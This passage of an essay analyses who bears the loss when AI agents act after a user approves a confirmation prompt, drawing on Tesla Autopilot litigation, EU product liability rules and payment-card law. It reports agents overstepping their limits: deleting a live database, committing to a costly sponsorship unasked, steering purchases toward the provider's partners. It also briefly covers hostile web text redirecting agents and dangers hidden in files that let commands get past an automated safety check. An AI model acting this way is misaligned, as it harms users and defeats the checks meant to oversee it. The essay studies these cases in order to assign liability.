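The provider usually gains little from any particular deletion and doesn't want angry customers. But an agent doesn't always work only for its user. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, which could steer people toward the company's advertising partners. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. A purchase prompt from such an agent is more like a cookie banner, because the company that designs the request also profits when the user agrees.

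If an agent's provider received a commission for proposing a contract, or had another conflict of interest involving the seller, Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act would require the agent to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the user had chosen full autonomy. Legal 500 expects this to favor agents funded by subscriptions, since they could buy things without asking.

Confirmation may be a weak remedy for the provider's conflict of interest. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that disclosure works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and that users may never see the options an agent passed over. A prompt might truthfully show that a hotel costs €140 and that the provider earns a commission, but the user still wouldn't know that the agent had skipped an equally good hotel at €110.

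## Whether a prompt protects the maker in a product liability case

An injured person can sue the maker of a defective product even if the two had no contract. In its defense, the maker could argue that a confirmation prompt was a warning, and that the user who approved the action was careless.

American courts distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, such as a car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake line. A design defect affects every item built to the same plan. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they wouldn't otherwise recognize. Every customer of an agent gets much the same software, so a user whose agent deleted the wrong folder would mostly claim a design or warning defect.

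The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes two tests for a defective design in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in a case against Tesla. Neither test requires a product to be completely safe. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it.

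A user's carelessness doesn't automatically defeat the claim, because makers can foresee some careless use. Under comparative fault, the jury instead assigns a percentage of the blame to each party that contributed to the harm.

### When a warning is enough

American courts have two competing rules about how far a warning protects the maker. Both come from the Restatements, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. Courts often follow a Restatement but don't have to.

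Under comment j to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), a seller who gives a warning may reasonably assume that people will read and heed it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. Under comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third) (1998), a warning doesn't replace a reasonably safe design. If a maker can reasonably design a danger out of the product, it must do so rather than leave much of the danger in place and warn about it. One reason given is that users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow a warning.

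Suppose an agent shows the accurate prompt "This will permanently delete the live customer database", and the user approves. The provider has a nearly complete defense under comment j, since the user only had to click "No" to prevent the deletion. A court applying comment l would still ask whether the provider could reasonably have made the deletion recoverable.

Comment j's assumption that users heed warnings fits badly with the evidence on prompts, since Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Some courts have also used the assumption to help injured people, by presuming that a user who got no proper warning would have heeded one. A user whose prompt hid the danger could rely on that presumption, and the provider could try to rebut it by citing the testers' 86% approval rate.

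States differ on which Restatement they follow. In 2015, Florida's Supreme Court declined to adopt the Third Restatement's approach for all design defect cases. Tesla lost a case in Florida even though the driver knew he was supposed to be watching the road.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S toward a T-intersection in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed, but he was also pressing the accelerator and traveling at 62 miles per hour. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the intersection and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert or brake.

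Whenever McGee switched on Tesla's steering feature, a message told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual said that the feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, and that ignoring the instructions could cause death. McGee hadn't read the manual, but he testified that he knew driving safely was his job. In three months, the car had shut him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot.

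Tesla asked the district court to dismiss the claims before trial. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the main ones go to a jury, for reasons that bear on agent prompts:

- The messages on the screen were "more akin to instructions than warnings", because they told the driver what to do without saying what could happen otherwise.
- An unread manual normally defeats a claim about its warnings. But a jury could find that Tesla had made the manual hard to get at on the touchscreen, in which case Tesla might be to blame for McGee's not reading it.
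- Makers don't have to warn of obvious dangers. Tesla said everyone knows that distracted driving is dangerous. The judge thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which was less obvious given the product's name and Tesla's publicity.
- McGee's carelessness didn't have to be the only cause. The plaintiffs' experts had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent.

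The judge did dismiss the manufacturing-defect claim, because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. She wasn't persuaded by the plaintiffs' argument that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects.

According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the main design arguments were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the whole verdict at $329 million, with $200 million in punitive damages and $129 million in compensation. Tesla's 33% share of the compensation is about $42.6 million, which matches the amounts in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's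 estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

The driver's mistakes therefore spared Tesla two-thirds of the compensation but none of the punitive damages, and it owed about $243 million in total.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. By my figures above, that limit would reduce punitive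 damages to about $128 million and the total to roughly $170 million.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's arguments in support of Tesla would also apply to agents. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) says that a reasonably safe product doesn't become unsafe because reckless people can misuse it, that juries shouldn't punish a company that adds one safety feature for not adding more, and that Florida law judges a design by the technology of its day. The facts on the last point are disputed. The brief says that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash, while the plaintiffs' experts testified that Cadillac already kept drivers from using its own system on unsuitable roads.

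### A database deleted with the user's approval

Suppose a programmer at a small company asks an agent to clear out old test data. The agent proposes to run "python3 reset_db.py", and the programmer clicks "approve". The script deletes the live customer database, which has no backup, and the company loses $100,000.

The prompt would probably fail as a warning. Florida law requires a warning to make the possible harm apparent, and this prompt names a script but no harm. The provider might argue that the danger of running an unread script is obvious to a programmer. The company could reply, using Judge Bloom's reasoning, that the relevant danger was relying on the agent to tell test data from live data. A general statement in the provider's terms that agents make mistakes resembles Tesla's manual, and would help only if users were likely to see it.

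If the prompt had said "This will permanently delete the live customer database", the provider would be in a much better position. The company would then have to explain why the programmer didn't read it. It could answer that the provider had buried the warning among hundreds of harmless prompts that looked the same. Florida courts consider a warning's placement and delivery as well as its wording, so habituation could be part of the case. No court has yet accepted that argument for an agent's prompt.

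A provider can easily foresee that users will approve prompts by reflex, especially if it has logged them doing so. This weakens any defense that the click was a misuse of the product. Tesla had recorded McGee's 23 lockouts and left him free to continue. The plaintiffs argued that a driver's carelessness should relieve a maker of all liability only if it was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre". Clicking "yes" on a routine-looking prompt hardly fits that description.

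Much would then depend on whether a safer design existed, such as an automated check or a recoverable copy. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, describes the Learned Hand test, a negligence rule under which a company is liable if preventing the harm would have cost less than the expected loss. Suppose one in 5,000 proposed deletions would destroy $100,000 worth of data. The expected loss is $20 per deletion. If users shown a prompt catch 14% of the bad deletions, the expected loss falls to $17.20, so a recoverable copy that costs $1 is still well worth making. The provider could respond that this calculation omits other drawbacks, such as the privacy risk of keeping data that users wanted deleted.

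### Proving that something else would have worked

The company must also show that the defect caused the loss, which normally means showing that a better product would more likely than not have prevented it. The experiments described earlier give a rough idea of how likely that is.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people caught 45% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 76% with a redesigned screen. Assume that anyone who caught a request with the first would also have caught it with the second. Then, among the 55% of cases that people missed, the redesigned screen would have saved

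(76 − 45) ÷ (100 − 45) = 56%.

That is barely more likely than not. With the full log, which raised the catch rate to 68%, the probability is 42%, so the claim would fail. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, under which a patient who lost a chance of recovery gets that fraction of the damages. The company would then receive 42% of its loss instead of nothing. The groups in that experiment were small, so a court should treat the percentages as rough estimates.

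The case for an automated check is stronger. In Anthropic's test, the check blocked 800 (88%) of the 910 dangerous commands that testers approved. But those commands looked dangerous, and when Wu, Chen and colleagues hid the danger in a file that the command ran, Claude Code's check on an OpenAI model let 62.7% of the dangerous tasks end in harm.

This is awkward for the company because if the text made the danger plain enough that the programmer looks careless for approving the command, a check would probably have caught it too. When the text hid the danger, the programmer looks blameless, though a check that reads only text might also have missed it. A recoverable copy works in both cases because it doesn't depend on how the command looks.

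### How a jury might divide the loss

In *Benavides* the injured people had approved nothing, so McGee's share of the blame reduced only what Tesla owed them. The company in the database example is in the position of both the victims and McGee, because it suffers the loss and its own employee clicked "approve".

Suppose a jury would blame the company 30% for giving the agent access to live data with no backup, and 55% if its programmer had also approved the deletion. The provider gets the rest of the blame. What the click costs the company then depends on the state:

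| Rule | Company bears without an approval | Company bears with an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault: the claimant recovers the other side's share | $30,000 | $55,000 |
| Florida since 2023: a claimant more than 50% at fault recovers nothing | $30,000 | $100,000 |

Responsibility transfer is 25 percentage points under the first rule and 70 under the second, where the click pushes the user's share of fault above 50%. A user with McGee's 67% share who sued for their own loss would get nothing under Florida's current rule.

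The company's claim might never reach a jury, however. Most states leave a business's purely financial losses to contract law rather than product liability, and it is unsettled whether deleted data count as damaged property. Courts also disagree about when software is a product. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let product claims over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead, but that case concerned a teenager's death rather than a financial loss. If only contract law applies, the provider's liability cap probably determines how much the company can recover, and the user's click makes little difference.

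### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) removes some of these obstacles for consumers. It counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give the date as 9 December because the original text did until it was corrected in May 2026.

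Older products stay under the previous rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new directive. This matters for agents because they change often. An update that let an agent delete files without asking might count as substantial if it raised the risk in a way the maker's original risk assessment had not foreseen.

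A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. A user can therefore argue that approving prompts by reflex is a foreseeable use. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective, so a provider can add an automated check without admitting that its old prompts were inadequate.

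The directive forbids makers to limit or exclude this liability by contract, so Anthropic's liability cap would not bind a consumer with a valid claim. A user's click to approve an action could still weaken their claim, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. The directive doesn't specify whether approving an unreadable prompt counts as fault, or how large a reduction it would justify.

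What other people do doesn't reduce what the maker owes the injured person. If hidden text on a web page led a defective agent to delete someone's photographs, the maker couldn't pay less just because an attacker wrote the text. If a man approved the deletion of his wife's photographs from a shared computer, she could normally claim the full amount from the maker, which might then try to recover part of it from him under national law.

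The directive covers only some kinds of loss, and only people, not companies, can claim:

| What a defective agent did | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Deleted a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes |
| Deleted a company's customer database | No, because the data are professional |
| Deleted a freelancer's folder of private and client files | Doubtful; the exclusion for data, unlike the one for other property, isn't limited to exclusively professional use |
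| Booked the wrong flight | Probably not, since it destroyed no property or data |
| Emailed a colleague's medical details to a stranger | Probably not, unless it caused a medically recognized psychological injury |

So the new rules do little for most users of coding agents at work. The directive does not affect any contract or negligence claims these users have under national law.

Consumers may also find it easier to get evidence. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include figures on how quickly users approve prompts. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes a defect, or its link to the damage, excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that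 it is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

All this depends on national legislation, which is due by 9 December 2026, and most countries were behind schedule. As of late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three of the 27 member states as finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Consumers normally can't sue a private company under a directive until their country has put it into national law, so a Spanish family might have to wait longer than a Hungarian one. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

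### California and Congress

Under AB 316, a 2025 California law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously, as Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI*. The law leaves other defenses in place, including arguments about foreseeability and other people's fault, so a provider can still argue that the user approved the action. AB 316 may therefore make a recorded approval more valuable to providers.

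Two U.S. Senate bills from 2025 would shift liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products, let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, and restrict contract terms that waive those rights, which would make a provider's terms less of a defense. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers publish enough about how the systems work and where they fail. That would put more of the burden on professional users, whether or not they had clicked to confirm an action.

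### Whether developers or users should pay

Herbosch thinks developers should usually bear the loss, because they can prevent harm most cheaply and can spread the cost through their prices. But he would hold users responsible when they understood the risk, and to the extent that they could make an informed choice. On that view, a user would have a good claim after approving a script they couldn't read, but a weak one after approving an overpriced dinner. Herbosch also thinks the duty to warn is limited, because a complex system's risks are hard to explain. He would go further than Judge Bloom did on manufacturing defects, treating poor training data as one and holding the developer liable even if it was careful.

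Yao starts from what the user authorized. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc (about $31,000) sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client chooses the goal but not the methods and generally isn't liable for how the contractor works. On this view, the developer may be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or a confirmation.

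The comparison is imperfect because a human contractor can be sued and may carry insurance, whereas an agent owns nothing. Yao therefore has to assign the contractor's liability to the company that built or deployed the agent. Someone who thinks users should be responsible for the tools they choose will not accept that step.

Yao's proposed standard of care would require an agent to describe an action and get the user's confirmation if the action is irreversible, legally significant or financially important, or if it affects third parties. A user who knowingly turns confirmation off may bear more of the blame, though a general waiver wouldn't excuse every harmful act. The developer would also have to keep tamper-evident logs, and a court could hold missing logs against the developer.

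A confirmation prompt would then help a developer both to show that it took reasonable care and to shift part of the blame to the user. Yao likes the standard partly because a court can easily check whether a product has the required features. But it is much harder to check whether a prompt works than whether it exists, and a court that checked only for its existence would reward a developer for a prompt that users approve without reading. Yao does ask whether Heyneman had a meaningful chance to verify the commitment. If he had clicked through a prompt, then to answer that question a court would need to know how often people catch a bad commitment on the same screen.

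## Payment cards: refunds and guarantees in place of approval

Under American card law, liability for fraud mostly doesn't depend on whether the customer was careful. If a thief uses someone's credit card number, the cardholder owes at most $50, and in practice usually nothing. Banks and shops cover the rest. A company that makes AI agents could likewise refund losses from the agents' mistakes instead of relying on users to prevent them.

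### What a cardholder owes after a theft

The federal government's Regulation Z covers credit cards, and its Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts.

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority from the cardholder, and the cardholder got no benefit from the use. If the bank says the use was authorized, the bank has to prove it.

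Under Regulation E, the limit on a customer's liability depends on how fast they report the problem. Someone who reports a lost debit card within two business days of noticing owes at most $50, and someone who takes longer can owe up to $500. A customer who doesn't report unauthorized transfers within 60 days after the bank sends the statement may be liable for the full amount of any later ones. But under the official commentary, carelessness with the card, such as writing the PIN on it, doesn't raise the limit.

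Visa and Mastercard go further with "zero liability" policies, under which customers normally pay nothing for unauthorized use. The companies exclude some business and prepaid cards, and they expect customers to take reasonable care and report problems promptly.

Customers still have to check their statements under these rules. That is much easier than judging an agent's confirmation prompt, because a statement lists transactions that have already happened.

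### One disputed payment

Suppose a thief uses a stolen credit card number to buy $180 headphones online. The cardholder spots the charge and reports it to the bank that issued the card. Under Regulation Z, she has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to dispute it in writing. She can withhold the $180 while the bank investigates, which may take up to two billing cycles but no more than 90 days.

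The issuer then starts a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment through the card network. The network takes $180 from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant and usually adds a fee. The merchant can accept the chargeback or dispute it with evidence, such as a delivery record. If the issuer and the merchant's bank still disagree, the network decides. A merchant that loses the dispute has lost the headphones, the $180 and the fee.

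Regulation Z also lets customers dispute purchases they did make, if they didn't accept the goods or the merchant didn't deliver them as agreed. A cardholder who ordered headphones and received a toaster can dispute the charge. Under the official commentary, she can't use this rule if she keeps the headphones but dislikes the sound. The issuer must credit her account if her claim is valid, but the merchant bears the loss in practice, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide to payments by AI agents from the law firm Goodwin.

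### The password box that moved the loss

Merchants usually bear the cost of fraud when a customer pays online without extra checks. In the early 2000s Visa introduced 3-D Secure, which Mastercard also adopted, as a way for merchants to avoid this cost. After the shopper types in a card number, the merchant's site sends them to the bank that issued the card, which originally asked for a password. The issuer tells the merchant whether the check succeeded, and if it did, the payment goes ahead. If a merchant uses the system and the purchase later turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer generally bears the loss.

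In *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010), Cambridge security researchers Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson called the system a textbook example of bad design. The password form often appeared inside the merchant's page without showing its own web address, so shoppers couldn't tell whether their bank or a criminal was asking for the password. Some banks had customers create the password during a purchase, after checking their identity with details a thief could find out, such as a date of birth.

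Murdoch and Anderson also objected to how 3-D Secure shifted losses. It moved them from the merchant to the bank, which could then try to move them to the customer by treating a correct password as proof that the customer had approved the payment or been careless. One British bank's terms made customers financially responsible for every use of its version. Murdoch and Anderson thought 3-D Secure spread despite its poor technology because it gave banks and merchants an incentive to adopt it.

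They wanted to keep confirmation, but have the bank ask customers, over a channel they could trust, whether they approved a particular sum for a particular merchant. EU law now requires something similar. Under the second Payment Services Directive, many online payments need strong customer authentication, which combines two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The approval must also be tied to the amount and the payee.

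Strong authentication appears to reduce card fraud. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in August 2024 that card payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without. The fraud rate was about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not be required. Some of that gap probably comes from thieves moving to places without the check, so a worldwide requirement might prevent less fraud than the comparison suggests. The comparison within Europe is biased in the other direction, because banks may skip the check for payments they consider low-risk, which lowers the fraud rate among unchecked payments.

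The same two institutions reported in December 2025 that fraud across all the payment types they studied came to €4.2 billion in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers, largely because criminals had tricked them into making the transfers themselves. Authentication such as a fingerprint scan stops a thief who has stolen a password, but it doesn't protect a customer who believes the criminal's story, and it makes the payment look properly authorized.

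Under European law, a bank's record that a card or app was used isn't automatically enough to prove that the customer authorized a payment or was grossly negligent. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer normally pays nothing for an unauthorized payment unless they committed fraud. With similar rules for agents, confirmation prompts could still prevent some harm, but a user's click wouldn't by itself settle who is responsible.

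Britain has gone further for bank transfers. Since October 2024, banks there have had to reimburse most people who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Unless they were grossly negligent, victims usually get their money back even though they approved the transfer, often after seeing a warning.

### British and American cash machines

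Earlier disputes over cash machines show how liability can affect the quality of a system. In 1980 a New York court heard a claim by Dorothy Judd, a Citibank customer who denied making withdrawals totaling $800. The bank relied on its computer records, but Judd had evidence that she was at work at the time, and the court believed her. American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was mistaken or lying.

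In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible because the bank held the records. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares banks in these countries with American banks. The European banks grew careless and eventually suffered waves of cash machine fraud. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

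This historical comparison covers only a few countries, and other differences between their banks may explain part of the result, but the mechanism is plausible. A bank that can blame the customer for a false withdrawal learns little from complaints and saves little by fixing the machine. An agent provider that can answer each complaint with a record of the user's click is in a similar position, even though it is the one that can change the software.

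### Giving an agent the card

Card law protects people from thieves, but it may not protect them from an agent they chose to use. Under Regulation E, if someone lends a friend a debit card to buy groceries and the friend buys a television, the purchase does not count as unauthorized unless the cardholder had already told the bank to stop accepting the friend's payments.

Goodwin applies the same reasoning to software. A debit payment is presumed authorized once the consumer has given an agent the means to pay, even if the agent does something the consumer didn't intend. For credit cards, the test is whether the agent had authority, and apparent authority is broad and arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

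So the user can lose the protection against unauthorized payments without approving any particular purchase. A per-action confirmation may therefore make little difference in a dispute with the bank, much as it does under providers' terms. It could matter more in a dispute between the user and the company that runs the agent. Goodwin considers that question unresolved and expects the answer to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

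The payment company Stripe tries to settle by contract who is responsible for an agent's purchases. Link, its digital wallet, lets users connect an agent to their saved cards. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), connecting an agent authorizes its purchases even if the user didn't intend them, they differ from the user's instructions, or they result from "bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations". The only exception is a technical failure on Stripe's side. Link's own protection against unauthorized transactions doesn't apply to these purchases, and Stripe decides on refunds case by case.

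Stripe also makes users responsible for approving each "Spend Request" where approval is required, but its terms define a Spend Request as the amount of money the agent presents for approval. A user could approve $400 with a fingerprint without having seen what the agent was buying.

Some companies keep agents out altogether. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks agents from shopping with cards customers have given them. Constantin's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (2026) reports that United Airlines has said it will stop agents from booking tickets and that Amazon doesn't let them buy on its site.

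### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for use with its dots. It was the company's second attempt at a shopping feature. The first, which OpenAI retired in March, let people tap "Buy" inside a chat. American Bazaar reports that it made mistakes and attracted few merchants, partly because OpenAI charged them a fee.

*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the product as the first wallet that keeps card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, they see the items, the total and the card, and approve with Face ID, a fingerprint or something similar. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiration date, and charges the real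 card behind it.

The fingerprint check and the token mainly protect against theft. Malicious text on a web page might cause a dot to fill a cart with gift cards, but it can't supply the user's fingerprint. If a shop leaks the token, the real card number isn't exposed. Neither measure helps much with a mistake in the cart, which the user still has to notice.

Constantin notes that each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. Users also keep their card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item. Under OpenAI's service terms, users are responsible for what a dot buys and raise errors with the bank or payment provider. The merchant remains responsible for delivery and returns. A buyer using the Wallet is therefore in roughly the same position as any online shopper, but with a better record of the purchase.

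At first, only American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro could use ChatGPT Wallet. In early December, OpenAI and American Express began extending it to Amex cardholders on the cheaper Plus plan (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*).

OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time, rather than approve each one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, welcomes this. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Wagman calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button". But when users stop reviewing each purchase, someone has to cover the cost of the bad ones.

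### American Express's promise

American Express offered an answer in April 2026. If a cardholder authorizes a registered agent to buy something and the agent gets it wrong, the company will protect the cardholder from the resulting charges. It calls this Amex Agent Purchase Protection. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions:

- The card must be a U.S. credit card issued by American Express.
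- The agent must be registered with the company and use its software kit for agents.
- The agent must have sent American Express the purchase intent, authenticated by the cardholder.
- The purchase must be an eligible error, such as one that departs from that intent.
- The cardholder must first have tried to return the purchase, where that is possible.

An eligible claim covers the whole price and other reasonable charges that follow directly from the mistake. American Express may reject claims about requests it can't verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples of such wording. Someone who asked for a really nice hotel would struggle to show that the agent had picked the wrong one. Cardholders also keep the ordinary right to dispute a charge.

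The protection was not in force when American Express announced it. Both the press release and the conditions say the company will offer it "in the future", with full terms to follow. The specification for registering agents was also still in development. ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use the company's system for agents, but using that system satisfies only one of the conditions, and the Wallet's launch doesn't show that the protection has taken effect.

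### A ticket for the wrong Friday

Suppose a user asks an agent for a flight from Chicago to Boston on Friday, March 5, and the agent buys a nonrefundable $400 ticket for Friday, March 12. For flights at least a week away, a federal rule requires airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to allow a full refund within 24 hours of booking. The user notices the mistake after three days, too late for a refund under this rule.

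Wagman describes a similar case, a family holiday with flights booked for the wrong weekend, and groups it with other purchases that are "authorized, delivered, and wrong". The user can hardly claim that the payment was unauthorized, since the agent had permission to buy a ticket. A claim that the airline didn't deliver as agreed is also weak, because the airline sold a seat on March 12 and will provide one. The user could argue that they never accepted the ticket, and Goodwin thinks the credit card rules leave some room for such an argument. If it succeeded, the airline would lose $400 even though it filled the order exactly as received.

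That leaves the agent's provider, or a guarantee. The outcome then depends on what the user approved and what the record contains:

| What happened | Likely result for the user |
|---|---|
| The agent bought the ticket without asking | Weak dispute with the bank; a possible claim against the provider for ignoring the date |
| The user approved a screen that showed March 12 | Weak dispute with the bank; a weaker claim against the provider, which can say the user accepted the new date |
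| The user approved a screen that showed only the airline and the price | Weak dispute with the bank; a better claim against the provider than with the date on screen |
| American Express's protection applies, and the authenticated intent says March 5 | Refund of the $400 and related charges, after the user has tried to cancel |
| American Express's protection applies, and the authenticated intent is the approved cart, with March 12 | Probably no refund, because the purchase matches the intent |

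How much the guarantee protects the user could depend on the last two rows. American Express's conditions refer to an intent the cardholder has authenticated, but don't specify whether that means the original request or the final cart. In ChatGPT Wallet, the user authenticates the cart. If the cart counts, the approval screen gives the user a chance to catch the wrong date, but they lose the guarantee if they miss it. Responsibility transfer would then be the full $400. If the original request counts, the user has the same chance to catch the mistake and still gets a refund if they miss it.

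### Signed mandates and the networks' rules

To apply a guarantee like this, the company needs a reliable record of what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides this through digitally signed records called mandates. An intent mandate sets out what the agent may buy when the user isn't there, such as a ticket for March 5 under $450. A cart mandate records the exact items and price the user has approved. Because mandates are signed, neither the provider nor the user can change the request without detection after a dispute begins.

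An intent mandate could help the owner of the wrong ticket more than an ordinary approval log, because it records the original date alongside the agent's choice. Wagman warns that a signature can prove what a user authorized, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in their interest. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities and conditions as well as spending limits, for example "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The agent would then ask before buying the ticket, but might buy a refundable blender without asking.

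Visa and Mastercard have both issued rules or guidance for purchases by agents. According to Goodwin, these are meant to slow adoption, make users define accurately what they are delegating, and keep the transactions secure. Visa requires companies that offer payments by agents to register with it, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction.

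A company that follows these rules will probably avoid fines from the network, but Goodwin notes that its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions. Goodwin also advises that the record has to show what the consumer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions, and that a checkbox isn't enough. For the wrong ticket, the record would need to show whether the date was on the screen.

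### Who would pay for the refunds

Mistakes still cost money under a guarantee. Suppose an agent's users make 10,000 purchases averaging $200, and the agent gets 50 of them wrong. If users can return half of the wrong items, the other 25 cost $5,000. A full guarantee would then cost 50 cents per purchase, plus the expense of handling claims.

Suppose instead that the agent asks before every purchase, each answer takes ten seconds, and users catch 60% of the mistakes they couldn't otherwise undo. The prompts save $3,000 and take about 28 hours of people's time, so they save about $108 per hour. If the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, they save only about $11 per hour. Refunds therefore become more attractive as agents get more accurate, at least for ordinary purchases. The calculation leaves out theft, which a security check can prevent however accurate the agent is.

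Refunds also create the moral hazard described earlier, and a few users will change their minds about a purchase and blame the agent. American Express addresses this by requiring customers to attempt a return first and by excluding vague requests and fraudulent claims. British banks can deduct up to £100 from most reimbursements to customers who were tricked, which gives people a small reason to be careful while still protecting careless customers from large losses.

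Experience with British and American cash machines suggests that moral hazard can be worse among providers than among users. If users bear every loss, the provider has less reason to improve the agent. If users bore a small part of each loss and the provider bore the rest, both would have a reason to take care.

Chargebacks put much of this cost on merchants, who are often badly placed to prevent it. An airline, for example, can't know that the passenger wanted a different Friday from the one the agent booked. Goodwin expects some consumers who merely regret a purchase to claim a delivery problem, since agents buy things quickly and without much deliberation. Large merchants can make the agent's provider take on this risk by contract, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power. A merchant with too many chargebacks also faces penalties or can lose the ability to take cards.

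Merchants can protect themselves by refusing agents. Their fraud filters may block agents even when the merchants don't want them to. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI has asked shops and payment companies to adjust their systems to recognize legitimate agent purchases. A refund system that charges merchants for agents' mistakes will give them less reason to cooperate.

Wagman suggests asking in advance which party can prevent each kind of harm most cheaply. The card industry took this approach when it introduced chip cards, making whichever side had not adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade. By the same logic, the provider would pay when an agent ignores the date in its instructions, the airline when its site shows the wrong date, and the user when they type the date wrong. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing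 the technical standards will agree on such a division themselves, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

### Losses that money does not repair

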